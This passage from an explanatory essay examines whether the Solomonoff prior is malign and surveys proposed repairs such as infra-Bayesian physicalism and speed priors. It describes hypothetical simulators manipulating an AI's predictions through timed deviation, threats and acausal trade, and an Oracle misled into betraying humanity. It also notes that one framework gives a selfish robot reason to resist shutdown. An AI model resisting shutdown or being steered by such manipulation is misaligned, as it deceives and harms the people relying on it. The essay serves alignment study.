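| They decide to imitate important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

On these guesses, the direct program has 2⁶⁶ times the weight of the agents' programs, and the robot's forecasts are safe. The critic later reduced the estimate for the channel to 25 bits, which still leaves the direct program 51 bits ahead. Christiano expects the opposite result, because he thinks it should be easier to specify a conspicuous pattern that agents could create than to specify what makes a decision important. The ranges in the table allow for this, since the agents could need only 47 bits while the direct program needs 100. Nobody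 has written either program, so both sides still rely on intuition, even in this most detailed attempt to settle the matter.

### Cost, competition and the moment to deviate

The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize a program for running a long time, but the agents inside it have to build their own computers. They may need to simulate vast numbers of other worlds to find decisions worth influencing, and they could use those computers for things they value more directly. Xu replies that the computation needed grows little with the number of targets, that there are many possible targets, and that some worlds will have far more computing power than others. The agents could still need too much computation if a decision depended on exact details of another world's history.

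Christiano adds that the agents can save resources by acting only some of the time. If they choose at random whether to act, with a 1% probability of acting, their programs lose about 7 bits of weight. If the agents' programs outweighed the honest ones by 1,000 to 1, acting half the time would still leave them 500 to 1 ahead, and their share of the forecast would fall only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Xu points out that a malign program can predict correctly for a million bits and then deviate without an extra instruction specifying when. The sticking lamp's program was longer than the alternating lamp's because it needed such an instruction. The malign program contains only the laws and starting conditions of the agents' world, and the agents choose the moment themselves. Similarly, a program that simulates a person from birth doesn't have to list the person's later plans. The deviation requires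 extra bits only to the extent that the agents were unlikely to choose it.

The convergence bound doesn't rule out such a deviation either. For the robot with a 32,000-bit world, it allows about 45,000 mistakes, and the agents may need only one. Their programs lose almost all their weight when the prediction fails, but by then the robot has acted on it. Wyeth argues that the danger should shrink with time, because moments that are easy to single out become rare and the robot will see many of them pass without interference. But the robot learns this slowly, and its expectation of interference could affect its behavior for many years, especially at important moments.

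A robot that acts on its forecasts may never collect the evidence that would correct them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic" prior that can keep AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, to any chosen computable policy. The prior gives high weight to worlds in which departing from the policy permanently ends all reward. As long as the policy yields reasonably good rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that the penalty was imaginary. This prior is deliberately bad, and extra exploration can help, but malign agents could exploit the same weakness by making threats. Wyeth notes that threats can stay credible longer than promises, because the robot may only find out whether a threat is real by disobeying.

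Agents in different worlds will also want different things. If their influences cancel, none of them has a reason to manipulate predictions. But worlds may rarely have nearly equal weight. A world whose program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the weight, so the simplest world whose agents care about a decision could dominate it. If a hundred worlds had equal weight, Xu suggests that the agents in each could act with a probability of 1% and gain a hundredth of the benefits on average. They might also form an *acausal trade*, an agreement between parties who can't communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the others would do.

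Wyeth doubts that such coordination would be easy, since no agent in a computable world can calculate the prior that all the parties are trying to influence. Competition wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts reliable either, because if there are so many manipulators that manipulation no longer benefits them, they already hold most of the weight.

### Influencing a prior that nobody can compute

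The agents live in a computable world, and no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so they can't simulate a person who consults it. They can simulate a person who uses a computable approximation, but working out how to influence the approximation may not tell them how to influence the prior itself.

Practical approximations are also likely to favour programs that finish quickly, because people want answers in a reasonable time. A program that must compute billions of years of stars and galaxies before it outputs anything useful will do badly under such an approximation. The objection says that agents can influence the true prior but can't predict how anyone will use it. It also says that they have little influence on fast approximations, even though they can predict how people will use those.

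Timing is a further difficulty. If a distant predictor gives weight to the agents' world by running it, then agents who simulate the predictor must also simulate a copy of themselves. The copy will lag behind them, as the laptop in Wolpert's example lagged behind the universe that contained it. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment will be in their past.

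Defenders reply that the agents can reason about the predictor without simulating it exactly. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which arguments will persuade ministers without building a replica of the government. Some chess programs choose good moves even though they assume both sides play at random beyond a certain depth.

Rough reasoning isn't always good enough, though. Air flows past a wing almost without friction, but friction in a thin layer at the surface has a large effect on the drag, so a theory that ignored it would get the drag badly wrong. Approximating a prior that contains one's own world might be a similar case. Sven Neth also argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that computable approximations need not converge. Agents who had mastered one approximation could therefore be wrong about the method a distant robot used.

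The agents' task would be easier if some world's physics allowed a device that could consult the true prior. They could simulate that world up to the first use of the device and prepare a separate message for each answer it might give. Specifying the answer would take them one bit for each bit of the answer, but it would take the honest programs just as many, because the answers look random to any program. Without such a device, the objection seems strong, because the true prior has no users for the agents to influence, and the methods that do have users may give the agents' world no weight.

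### Refusing to be influenced

Simulators gain by interfering only if the robot responds. They have no reason to simulate a robot that would never respond, so perhaps the robot can protect itself by deciding in advance never to do so. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues for this reason that the malign prior is more a problem of decision theory than of belief.

Other participants in the discussion object that the robot needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory, and that it couldn't tell which hypotheses are malign. It would see only that its world-model predicts disaster for most of its available actions. The commenter answers that the world-model would include the robot itself, and that a robot known to resist manipulation should consider it unlikely that anyone has simulated it. Making this precise requires a theory of what would follow if the robot's decision procedure gave a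 different answer, and nobody in the discussion could supply one.

A robot that considers only what its actions cause could still be vulnerable to such schemes, despite the suggestion that it is safe because nothing it does can affect the simulators' reasons for creating it. Suppose the robot believes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience. It would then calculate that obeying will probably cause a reward, which gives it a reason to obey.

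Xu considers whether distrust could solve the problem on a larger scale. If people in every world conclude that the prior is malign, nobody will use it, and agents will gain nothing by influencing it. But the incentive would return if even one world with plenty of computing power used the prior before anyone noticed the danger.

Refusal helps even less when the system only makes forecasts, because the weights determine the forecast before anyone decides what to do about it. To ignore the manipulated forecasts, people would have to know which ones the agents had changed.

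### The same worry without the Solomonoff prior

David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) starts with a story about an honest, superintelligent Oracle. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and must either go to war or give up territory. Humanity asks the Oracle how likely its President is to approve of each decision ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war, and the President would be glad to have fought it.

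But the Oracle also considers Bostrom's simulation argument. Simulating only an Oracle and its inputs takes little computation, so many civilisations might run millions of such simulations of moments like this. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in one, and that values like the aliens' are more common in the universe than human ones. Simulators with such values would show it a satisfied President if it recommended giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. It therefore predicts that giving in will please the President, and the real humans lose their territory as a result.

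In Matolcsi's story, the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's version they gain it by having a short description. Matolcsi uses the Solomonoff prior only for infinite universes, where one can't count simulations and needs another way to weight them.

Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in the arrangement. The Oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are simulated. A farmer in the lost territory can reason that someone who only wanted to deceive an Oracle would not have simulated the farmer's life in such detail. The Oracle has heard only one sentence from the farmer, so it can't rule out that this sentence is the only part of the farmer that was simulated.

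The humans also asked for a probability even though they cared about consequences. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the Oracle is simulated, but a decision in the original world affects a million times as many people as one in a simulation. The original world should then count about a thousand times as much in the decision as the simulation. Humans who weighed the choice this way would go to war. This seems a good answer for anyone who values outcomes in proportion to their size, but someone who cares only about their own future can't use it.

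The Oracle's guess about the simulators' values is the weakest part of the story. A commenter on Wyeth's post objects that the simulation hypothesis alone is compatible with anything, so the Oracle can't infer from it what simulators want. Wyeth replies that simulators' values may have regularities that push forecasts in a common direction. Even so, the Oracle needs much more than a high probability of being simulated to conclude that the simulators favour the aliens.

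### Whether frequent use makes the prior safer

One can accept that the Solomonoff prior is malign and still regard this as a curiosity. One estimate that finds the prior malign compares the honest program with the agents' program part by part. The honest program needs the laws of the robot's universe, a description of the robot's type of computer, and a code that singles out this computer from others of its type. The agents' program needs the laws of their universe, a rule for finding their message, and a code that singles out this use of the prior from the others they want to influence.

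If the laws and rules are about equally long, only the lengths of the codes matter. Suppose the universe contains 2⁶⁰ computers of the robot's type. The honest program needs 60 bits to pick out one of them. If only one of these computers ever consults the prior, the agents don't need those 60 bits and win easily. If all of them consult it for equally important decisions, the agents need the same 60 bits and have no advantage. The first high-stakes use of the prior would therefore be the most dangerous, and using it routinely everywhere would make it safer.

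On this view, the problem hardly matters for real AI systems. Nobody has a device that computes the Solomonoff prior, and practical learning methods ignore programs they can't run. An AI system could try to work out the agents' wishes by abstract reasoning, but unless it simulated a simple world's inhabitants, it would have difficulty knowing how they would want to change a particular string of bits.

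Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, is less reassured. In a review of Xu's post, she argues that a powerful AI could learn general facts about which simple worlds produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want, much as one can predict a crowd's behaviour without simulating each person. Someone replied that they could hardly imagine believing any argument of this kind with more than 95% confidence. Kosoy asked them to imagine that the theory also explained the exact values of physical constants, and that nothing else did. Such a theory would be persuasive, but none exists, and an AI would need one before the concern became practical.

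### Would a prior over laws escape?

Measuring simplicity over laws alone removes the problem of privilege, but the argument still applies. Agents who want to deceive the robot don't need a law that mentions its camera. They can live in a world with entirely ordinary laws and take an interest in the camera for their own reasons.

Law simplicity could make the problem worse, because it doesn't count the bits needed to locate the observer. If a world with agents takes 128 bits and our physics takes 16,000, the agents' world starts out 2¹⁵⁸⁷² times as probable. The robot must then add a rule for self-location, such as the self-sampling assumption, under which the agents' world loses probability if few of its observers have the robot's record. But even if only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them does, and the robot is the only observer in our universe, the agents' world would still be 2¹⁴⁸⁷² times as probable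 as ours. If the laws were equally long, the number of simulations would decide the matter, as in Matolcsi's story.

A law-based measure can block the easiest forms of manipulation if it also restricts the bridge rule. The robot could require that its observations be the inputs to a physical process that carries out the robot's computations. Star-sized clumps of matter that spell out its camera file would not meet this requirement, so the agents would have to build or simulate the robot itself. That would take more resources, but a faithful simulation would satisfy the rule.

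Kosoy's review attributes this vulnerability to modelling the learner as a Cartesian agent. In her story, wizards summon a being to save their world. Ordinary laws explain everything the being sees, but not why it is this being rather than a wizard or some water in the sea. The being can explain that by supposing that simulators are interested in it, so it decides to serve them. In her view, any learner is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, models itself as a Cartesian agent and can reason well enough about likely simulators, whether or not it uses the Solomonoff prior.

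Her diagnosis suggests that a successful repair would need the robot to take it as given that it is a physical machine using a prior to make an important decision. The honest hypotheses would then benefit from the anthropic update as well. In the formula, this means dividing the honest weight by h(T) too, so the agents would win only if their programs outweighed all the honest ones before any targeting. Kosoy's own proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, places the learner inside the world it reasons about.

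This would deal with the advantage from the prior's false assumption about the learner, but simulators could still gain weight by running enormous numbers of accurate copies. To resist them, the robot would need a self-location rule that gives the copies little total weight, or a decision rule that considers how much depends on its choice in each world.

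## A prior over physical worlds: infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, measures simplicity over descriptions of the world and gives the learner's inputs no special place in them. Each hypothesis describes a world from the outside, without a bridge rule or directions for finding the robot, and the robot then searches that world for its own program. If the world runs the program on certain inputs, the robot should expect to see those inputs there, as Kosoy explains in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

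The search needs a rule for deciding whether a world runs a given program. The rule has to work for any program in any kind of physics, and it can't be a list of voltages and memory addresses, since that would reintroduce a bridge rule. Most of the mathematics goes into this rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the *bridge transform*.

### Outputs and histories

A *computational universe* assigns an output, 0 or 1, to every program on a finite list. One program might test whether 13,872,901,381 is prime. Another might be the robot's own program, which works out which hand to lift after the robot sees a red room. Three programs give eight computational universes. Only one is mathematically correct, and the robot doesn't know which because it hasn't worked out every output. Programs that never finish get an output too, which does no harm because nothing the robot sees could contradict it.

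A *physical history* is everything that happens in a world from beginning to end. Different hypotheses can describe histories in different terms, such as quantum fields, atoms or the cells of the Game of Life.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about which computational universe is correct and which history occurs. The two can depend on each other. For example, if somebody runs the primality test on a laptop, the digit on the screen should match the program's output. A hypothesis concerns pairs (y, x), where y is in the set Γ of computational universes and x is in the set Φ of histories.

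The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, the set α of computational universes that the history leaves open. The world runs a program if all the members of α agree about the program's output. Kosoy's informal version is that a world runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An infra-Bayesian robot represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian uses. It doesn't rank them by probability, and it judges each plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

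Suppose the robot thinks the chance of a door being unlocked is between 30% and 80%. Trying the door is worth 10 points if it is unlocked and nothing otherwise, while staying put is worth 4 points. At worst, trying the door has an expected value of 3 points, so the robot stays put. If it had used the midpoint of 55%, it would have expected 5.5 points and tried the door.

The reason for this caution is that the usual Bayesian guarantees hold only if the robot's hypotheses include the true world or something close to it. A robot inside the world can't store a complete description of a world larger than itself. Kosoy gives an example in which the even-numbered bits of a stream follow a learnable rule and the odd-numbered bits don't match any of the learner's hypotheses. If a Bayesian treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses when only a third of them are ones, the mismatch can stop it from learning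 the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can make no assumptions about the odd bits and still learn the rule. Averaging over the set would reduce it to a single distribution and bring the problem back.

### One program and one lamp

The bridge transform also needs these sets for a separate reason, which a small example shows. Suppose there is one program that outputs 0 or 1, and a history records only whether a lamp is on or off. The robot has no opinion about the output, so its set allows any probability from zero to one that the output is 1.

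| The lamp | Chance of being on if the output is 0 | Chance of being on if the output is 1 | Overlap | Probability that the world runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired to the program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wired with a fault | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Not connected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

The bridge transform considers every possible account of what the history leaves open. It keeps those for which we can switch the output to its other value wherever the account leaves the output open, and still get a result that the original hypothesis allows.

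One possible account of the wired lamp is that the output is 1, the lamp is on, and the history leaves the output open. Switching the output to 0 while keeping the lamp on gives a combination that the hypothesis forbids, so the account fails and the world must run the program. For the unconnected lamp, the same switch doesn't change the probability that the lamp is on, so the account passes and the program may not be running.

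The faulty lamp falls in between. Any part of the account that leaves the output open has to fit both outputs, so it can include at most 0.2 of probability with the lamp on (the smaller of 0.2 and 0.7) and 0.3 with it off (the smaller of 0.8 and 0.3). These add up to the overlap of 0.5. One can picture a lamp that obeys the program half the time, and the other half ignores it and comes on with probability 0.4. That lamp has exactly the chances in the table. In general, for a program with two outputs about which the robot has no opinion,

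greatest probability that the world does not run the program = Σ min(P(x | 0), P(x | 1)),

where the sum is over all histories x.

Now suppose the robot uses ordinary probabilities and is 99% sure that the output is 0, and the lamp is unconnected. If an account leaves the output open with probability q, switching the output to 1 in all of those cases gives 1 a probability of at least q. The hypothesis limits that probability to 1%, so q is at most 1%. The robot must conclude that the world almost certainly runs the program, although nothing in the world depends on it. By the same argument, a robot that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 must conclude that every world runs that sum. This is why Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities more or less all programs are always running.

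### How the robot finds itself

The robot's program takes a record of past observations and actions and outputs the next action. Suppose a hypothesis describes a building that contains a red room. The hypothesis predicts that the robot will see the room if the building's history depends on whether the program outputs "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand" when its record ends with a red room. That dependence means the world runs the program on that record.

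This prior isn't defined in terms of cameras or pixels, so a hypothesis has no ready-made bridge rule for its laws to reuse. A law that changes the fine-structure constant when a camera frame is uniform must therefore describe the camera in physical terms or contain something like the robot's own program, and either makes the law long. The robot can also represent its own destruction, because the world stops running its program if an anvil lands on it.

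The robot chooses what to do in four steps:

1. It gives each hypothesis a prior that falls as the hypothesis's description gets longer.
2. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and then drops the physical histories, which different hypotheses describe in different terms. The remaining beliefs are only about programs, namely their outputs and which of them the world runs.
3. For each policy, meaning a complete plan for responding to every possible record, it keeps only the cases in which its program behaves as the policy requires.
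4. It picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss, where loss is a number for how bad an outcome is.

The third step has an exception for false memories. If somebody starts a copy of the robot with invented memories, the robot treats that copy's behaviour as outside its control. Otherwise it would have to plan for the possibility that its whole record was invented, and it could never learn from the record. Kosoy and Appel call their definition of a genuine memory tentative.

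### Existing, and existing many times

A Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, so theories about its origins explain nothing for it, but a physicalist robot can treat its existence as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors, and the world runs the robot's program with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Other things being equal, the first hypothesis counts nine times as much in the robot's choices, because the robot has nothing to decide in a world that doesn't run its program.

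Kosoy's theory ignores the number of copies, though, on the grounds that nobody can say what it is. Two servers in different rooms that run the same program look like two copies. It is less clear that there are still two if the servers are moved into one room, or replaced with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. It is also unclear whether a computer with thicker wires counts as more than one copy. UDASSA gives such a computer more weight. In Kosoy's theory, a world either runs the program on a given record or doesn't, possibly with some probability in between.

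The theory can handle two of the enormous worlds discussed earlier. The counting universe prints the same digits whatever the robot's program would output, so by the lamp test there is no reason to think that it runs the program. A world that runs every program runs the robot's program on every possible record. Much the same experiences therefore occur whatever the robot decides, so the hypothesis has little influence on the decision. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge exceptions, such as a robot that cares only about its actions and not about what it observes.

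The presumptuous philosopher problem is harder to avoid. Suppose any given observer has one chance in 10³⁰ of matching the robot's exact record. A universe of 10 billion observers then has about one chance in 10²⁰ of containing the robot, and a universe of 10²² observers has about one in 10⁸. The larger universe gets a trillion times as much weight, as it would under the self-indication assumption. This advantage stops growing only when a universe is large enough that it almost certainly contains the robot.

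### What it does about simulators

Christiano's malign agents benefit from choosing where in their world to write their message. Kosoy says that if their choice shortens the bridge rule by 100 bits, the robot will consider their hypothesis 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it otherwise would. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule to shorten, so the agents lose this advantage. They must also actually run the robot's program, as under the restricted bridge rule considered earlier, and running it a trillion times gives them no more advantage than running it once.

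Kosoy and Appel claim that the agents' hypothesis will no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, not that manipulation becomes impossible. This could allow a defence in which the robot acts only when its leading hypotheses agree.

Kosoy also conjectures that some version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem holds for physicalists. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event, even if they have seen different evidence. Cartesian agents don't start with the same prior, because each one's prior concerns its own inputs. A robot could therefore conclude that it is in a simulation while its owner, with much the same evidence, rightly concludes the opposite. Two physicalists in the same world would share a prior over worlds, so the conjectured theorem would rule out this kind of disagreement.

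The weak point is that the prior still favors worlds with shorter laws. In Kosoy's own account of the attack, the agents live in a universe with simpler physics than ours, so their world could get far more weight than ours, as it could under law simplicity. Removing the penalty for the bridge rule doesn't prevent this, and it also removes the penalty the agents would have faced for an especially awkward route to the robot. The claim that malign hypotheses lose their overwhelming advantage therefore depends on there being no very simple worlds with ambitious inhabitants, and nobody knows whether such worlds exist.

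### What the theorems cover

Kosoy and Appel proved their results for finite lists of programs, finite sets of histories and a fixed time limit, but they argue for their larger claims only informally.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The bridge transform always exists, and ignoring α gives back the original hypothesis | Proved |
| The overlap formula for a program with two outputs | Proved |
| A more detailed description of the same world can reveal additional running programs but never removes any | Proved for the 2021 version |
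| In a world that really does consist of an agent and a separate environment, the robot's loss is the ordinary Cartesian one | Proved, if nothing in the environment simulates the robot on records it never has |
| Clauses about the robot's own sensors get no discount | Argued |
| The robot learns faster without bridge rules | Argued |
| Malign hypotheses lose their overwhelming advantage | Argued |
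| Physicalists in the same world agree | Conjectured |

Kosoy and Appel argue that each bit of a bridge rule can hinder practical learners far more than it hinders a Solomonoff predictor. By the convergence bound, a 10,000-bit rule causes that predictor to make at most about 14,000 extra mistakes, which seems tolerable. But a robot that must guess an n-bit password to get any reward needs about 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra bit doubles the number of attempts. This makes the claim about faster learning plausible, but proving it would require a bound on the physicalist robot's losses, which they haven't established. Kosoy told Filan what a simple bound might look like. If some experiment would reveal which world the robot is in with almost no loss, the robot should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

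### The monotonicity principle

In the 2021 version, the robot can become certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy calls this odd consequence the version's most controversial feature. In the example of the unconnected lamp, the account in which the history leaves the output open passes the test, but so does the account in which the history settles the output, because then there is nothing to switch.

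The reason is that any description of the world might be approximate. A theory of quantum fields could summarize finer processes, and those processes could be running programs that the summary leaves out.

This, combined with worst-case choice, restricts the goals the robot can have. Suppose it assigns a loss of 10 to a world that runs a program for a suffering person, and a loss of 0 to a world that doesn't. It can switch the computer off at an added loss of 1. The program might still be running somewhere in the finer details afterward, so the worst case still includes the loss of 10. Switching the computer off would only add 1 to the worst-case loss, so the robot leaves it on.

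The general form of this restriction is the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs can never increase the loss for given outputs. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both as the best. It may prefer the red room to the green one, but it can't prefer having no experience to being in the red room, however unpleasant that room is.

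For a selfish robot, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. For a robot that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. Most people would reject both conclusions. The principle also shaped how Kosoy and Appel defined the loss of a selfish robot that has several copies. That loss depends only on the copy that fares best.

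Kosoy and Appel offered several responses. Perhaps people aren't perfect physicalists, or the formalism is wrong. Perhaps an agent can never be sure that death is the end, so it ranks death according to the afterlives it thinks possible. They also considered accepting the consequences, arguing that in practice an AI with this restriction would rarely make serious mistakes, because it would err mainly when every available future was worse than destruction. But they found an exception when the AI is asked to compromise between two users, Alice and Bob. It might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world could contain terrible things happening to a copy of Bob. The AI would count Alice's world as a gain and ignore what happens to Bob there.

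### The 2025 repair

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle with a *conservative bridge transform*, based on an idea of Kosoy's. The transform starts from the accounts that leave as much open as possible while still passing the test. A program then counts as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be running.

For the lamps in the table, "at least 0.5" becomes exactly 0.5, and the unconnected lamp's world doesn't run the program. The robot can now be certain that switching off the computer ends the suffering, so it accepts a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 10. A selfish robot with several copies can also care about all of them instead of only the luckiest one.

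The repair loses a property of the original transform, under which making a hypothesis more specific could never add possibilities to the result. Suppose there is one program and only one possible physical history. If the robot has no idea what the program outputs, the conservative transform implies that the world certainly doesn't run it. If the robot instead hypothesizes that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world certainly does run it.

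This makes it hard to treat the running of a program as a fact about the world. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel noticed a version of the problem, which is that any mathematical fact a hypothesis asserts automatically counts as settled by physics. They suggested that once a robot has learned a fact, the world contains that fact, because the robot is part of the world. That seems reasonable for facts the robot has worked out, since working them out is a computation. It's less convincing for a hypothesis that merely assumes the fact, and they left the question open.

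The repair also calls into question the framework's main application to physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops an interpretation of quantum theory from the framework, which it describes as "still somewhat tentative". As Kosoy explained the idea to Filan, every measurable quantity takes a single value with the usual quantum probability, and the hypothesis leaves the correlations between different quantities open. In an ordinary experiment, Angélica would have one record of her silver atoms instead of 2ⁿ. But the choice of correlations depends on the monotonicity principle, which makes the worst case the one in which the world runs the fewest programs. Several of the proofs also use the principle, so they need checking against the conservative transform.

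### Do only computations matter?

Both versions require the robot to care only about which programs run and what they output. A robot that wants paperclips must choose a model of physics in which it can define a paperclip, and then want the world to run the computations that make up a paperclip-filled universe in that model. It would therefore value a detailed simulation of a paperclip as much as a metal one.

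Filan tested this by comparing a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one with a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that if both run the same programs, the robot can't prefer either. She suggested that some people might find this liberating, since they no longer need to ask whether we are "really" in a simulation. Someone who wants a real garden rather than a perfect recording of one will find it hard to accept. The same view applies to the robot's own thinking. If the robot simulates a suffering person in enough detail to predict everything they would do, that person's suffering counts as much as anyone's, so the robot has a reason to use rough estimates instead.

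Kosoy has since renamed the framework *formal computational realism*. She remarks that one could even see it as a rejection of physicalism, because a physical theory in this framework is meaningless without beliefs about computations.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a 2025 post, presents an argument that a preference for short programs counts against this whole outlook. The argument comes from a talk by a writer known as cube_flipper and concerns conscious experience. *Computationalism* here is the view that what an experience is like depends only on the computation the brain performs. Its rival, confusingly also called physicalism, identifies experience with some fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. The argument has five premises:

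1. Solomonoff's method is a good standard for what to believe.
2. A model of the world should consist of physical laws, a bridge from physical states to experiences, and a pointer to one's own place.
3. A bridge that goes through computations is longer than one that goes straight from physics to experience.
4. The direct bridge fits our experience at least as well.
5. A theory of consciousness is the same thing as a theory of this bridge.

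If all five premises are true, we should prefer the direct bridge. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. To read a computation off a laptop, one must interpret voltages as logic gates, gates as machine code, and machine code as a program in some higher language, and each layer lengthens the description. If the layers added 200 bits, the computationalist bridge would start out 2²⁰⁰ times less likely.

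The post's author resists the conclusion but finds the third premise hard to deny without a short, general definition of what it means for a physical system to perform a computation. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition.

One commenter imagined a person who keeps moving between kinds of hardware while their computation stays the same. Unlike a computational bridge, a direct bridge would need a new clause for each kind. The author answered that a defender of the direct bridge expects the person's experience to change with the hardware, and might dismiss any report to the contrary as a delusion. This reply protects the theory but makes it very hard to test.

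Another commenter objected that the bridge is part of our description of the world, not of the world itself, so its length isn't evidence of whether it is true. That objection would also count against using simplicity to judge physical laws, unless one can explain why laws are different. A third suggested that experience might follow necessarily from physical law, in which case neither kind of bridge should add any bits to the description. This would defeat the argument, but the commenter presented it only as a hope.

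The bridge transform is a candidate for the missing definition. It is one fixed rule for every program and every material, and it has no layers, because it depends only on whether the history would differ if the program's output did. If it works, computationalists can reject the third premise. It also answers part of Bensinger's objection to building in a fixed bridge rule, since the rule still holds when the robot's program moves to new hardware.

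However, some of the missing length may only have moved into the hypothesis, because the rule needs a hypothesis that already links histories to outputs. For a laptop, that link depends on how the voltages carry out the program. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify such links. Kosoy answered that the prior should allow every possible link and that evidence should narrow them down. That is a sensible way to learn the links, but any link that doesn't follow easily from the laws still adds length to the robot's hypothesis.

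### The choice of language and the lack of an algorithm

Whether the input channel loses its privilege also depends on the language in which hypotheses describe physics. If that language had the robot's camera as a basic term, the clause about uniform frames would be short again. Kosoy and Appel assume that the physical terms will be natural and impartial. Lewis has the same requirement for laws of nature, and it raises the same question of who decides what is natural.

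A less contrived version of this problem arises from Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal to measure length relative to everything a learner has access to, which includes the robot's own program. A hypothesis could then single out the robot with a short pointer instead of spelling out its code, and the penalty for treating it as special would mostly vanish. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that measuring length relative to the agent's source code might make the Cartesian and physicalist pictures roughly equivalent for a selfish agent. The two repairs therefore conflict, because Ebtekar and colleagues give the prior access to what the robot knows, while infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps the robot's program out of the language.

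There is no standard prior over physicalist hypotheses yet. Kosoy suggests adapting Solomonoff's construction by letting each program consult a source whose answers the robot assigns no probabilities to, which would turn each program into a set of distributions. In 2021, defining a natural candidate was still future work.

This choice determines whether a computer could carry out the method. With a prior like Solomonoff's, the best policy is uncomputable, as it is for AIXI. A version with limits on memory and running time would be computable but would require an extremely large amount of computation. Very simple classes of hypotheses might allow efficient algorithms, but they would leave out most of the worlds that make the framework interesting.

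Kosoy has also proposed a definition of successful learning for such agents. A learning module first runs computational experiments in a simulator, then writes a program for a controller that interacts with the outside world. The definition requires the agent to learn mathematical facts, such as what its plans would lead to under its existing beliefs about physics. It doesn't require the agent to discover which physical world it is in, because some worlds contain traps, and a failed experiment there can't be repeated. The physical prior therefore has to be good from the start, but it is the part of the framework nobody has yet specified.

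## Charging for computing time, and putting the agent inside the hypothesis

Less drastic repairs than infra-Bayesian physicalism keep a prior over programs but change either how much weight each program gets or what it has to produce. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, for example, so *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposes a prior that gives less weight to programs that take longer to run.

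### A price on running time

The *speed prior* comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps, so in phase 10 an eight-bit program gets four steps and a ten-bit program gets one. A program that needs t steps to print the robot's record therefore first finishes at about phase l + log₂ t. The prior gives phase i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ and multiplies it by 2⁻ˡ for each program that finishes. Up to a constant factor, a program's total weight is

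2^(−2l) / t.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) adds a version that penalizes length only once, with weight 2^(−l) / t. In both versions, doubling the running time halves the weight, as adding one bit to the program does under the Solomonoff prior.

Suppose a 100-bit program simulates a small world and reads the camera's record from it in 2⁶⁰ steps, about a billion billion. Suppose also that a 130-bit program uses a shortcut to produce the same record in 2²⁰ steps, about a million.

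| Prior | Weight of the short, slow program | Weight of the longer, fast program | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ | The slow one, by a billion to one |
| Length charged once, and time | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ | The fast one, by a thousand to one |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2⁻²⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁸⁰ | The slow one, by a million to one |

The two speed priors disagree because Schmidhuber's penalizes the extra 30 bits twice. Anyone who trades length against time has to decide how much computing time counts the same as one bit of length, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

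Schmidhuber (2003) penalizes computing time because he assumes, in *The New AI*, that a machine with limited resources is computing the universe deterministically. All the things that take more than t steps to compute should then have a combined probability of at most about 1/t. It follows that the universe has at most one chance in 2ⁿ of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* puts the chance that history will continue into the procedure's next phase at no more than 50%. Schmidhuber also predicts that radioactive decay will turn out to follow some fast pseudo-random rule, and that large quantum computers will not work well.

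A robot can use the speed prior for forecasting without believing any of this. An endless stream takes endless time to print, so its prior is zero, but the forecasts can still be good. If a k-bit program prints the first n bits in t(n) steps, the prior of the record under the once-charged version never falls below 2⁻ᵏ/t(n). By the halving argument that gave the Solomonoff bound, the number of times the robot gives the true bit a probability of a half or less is at most

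k + log₂ t(n).

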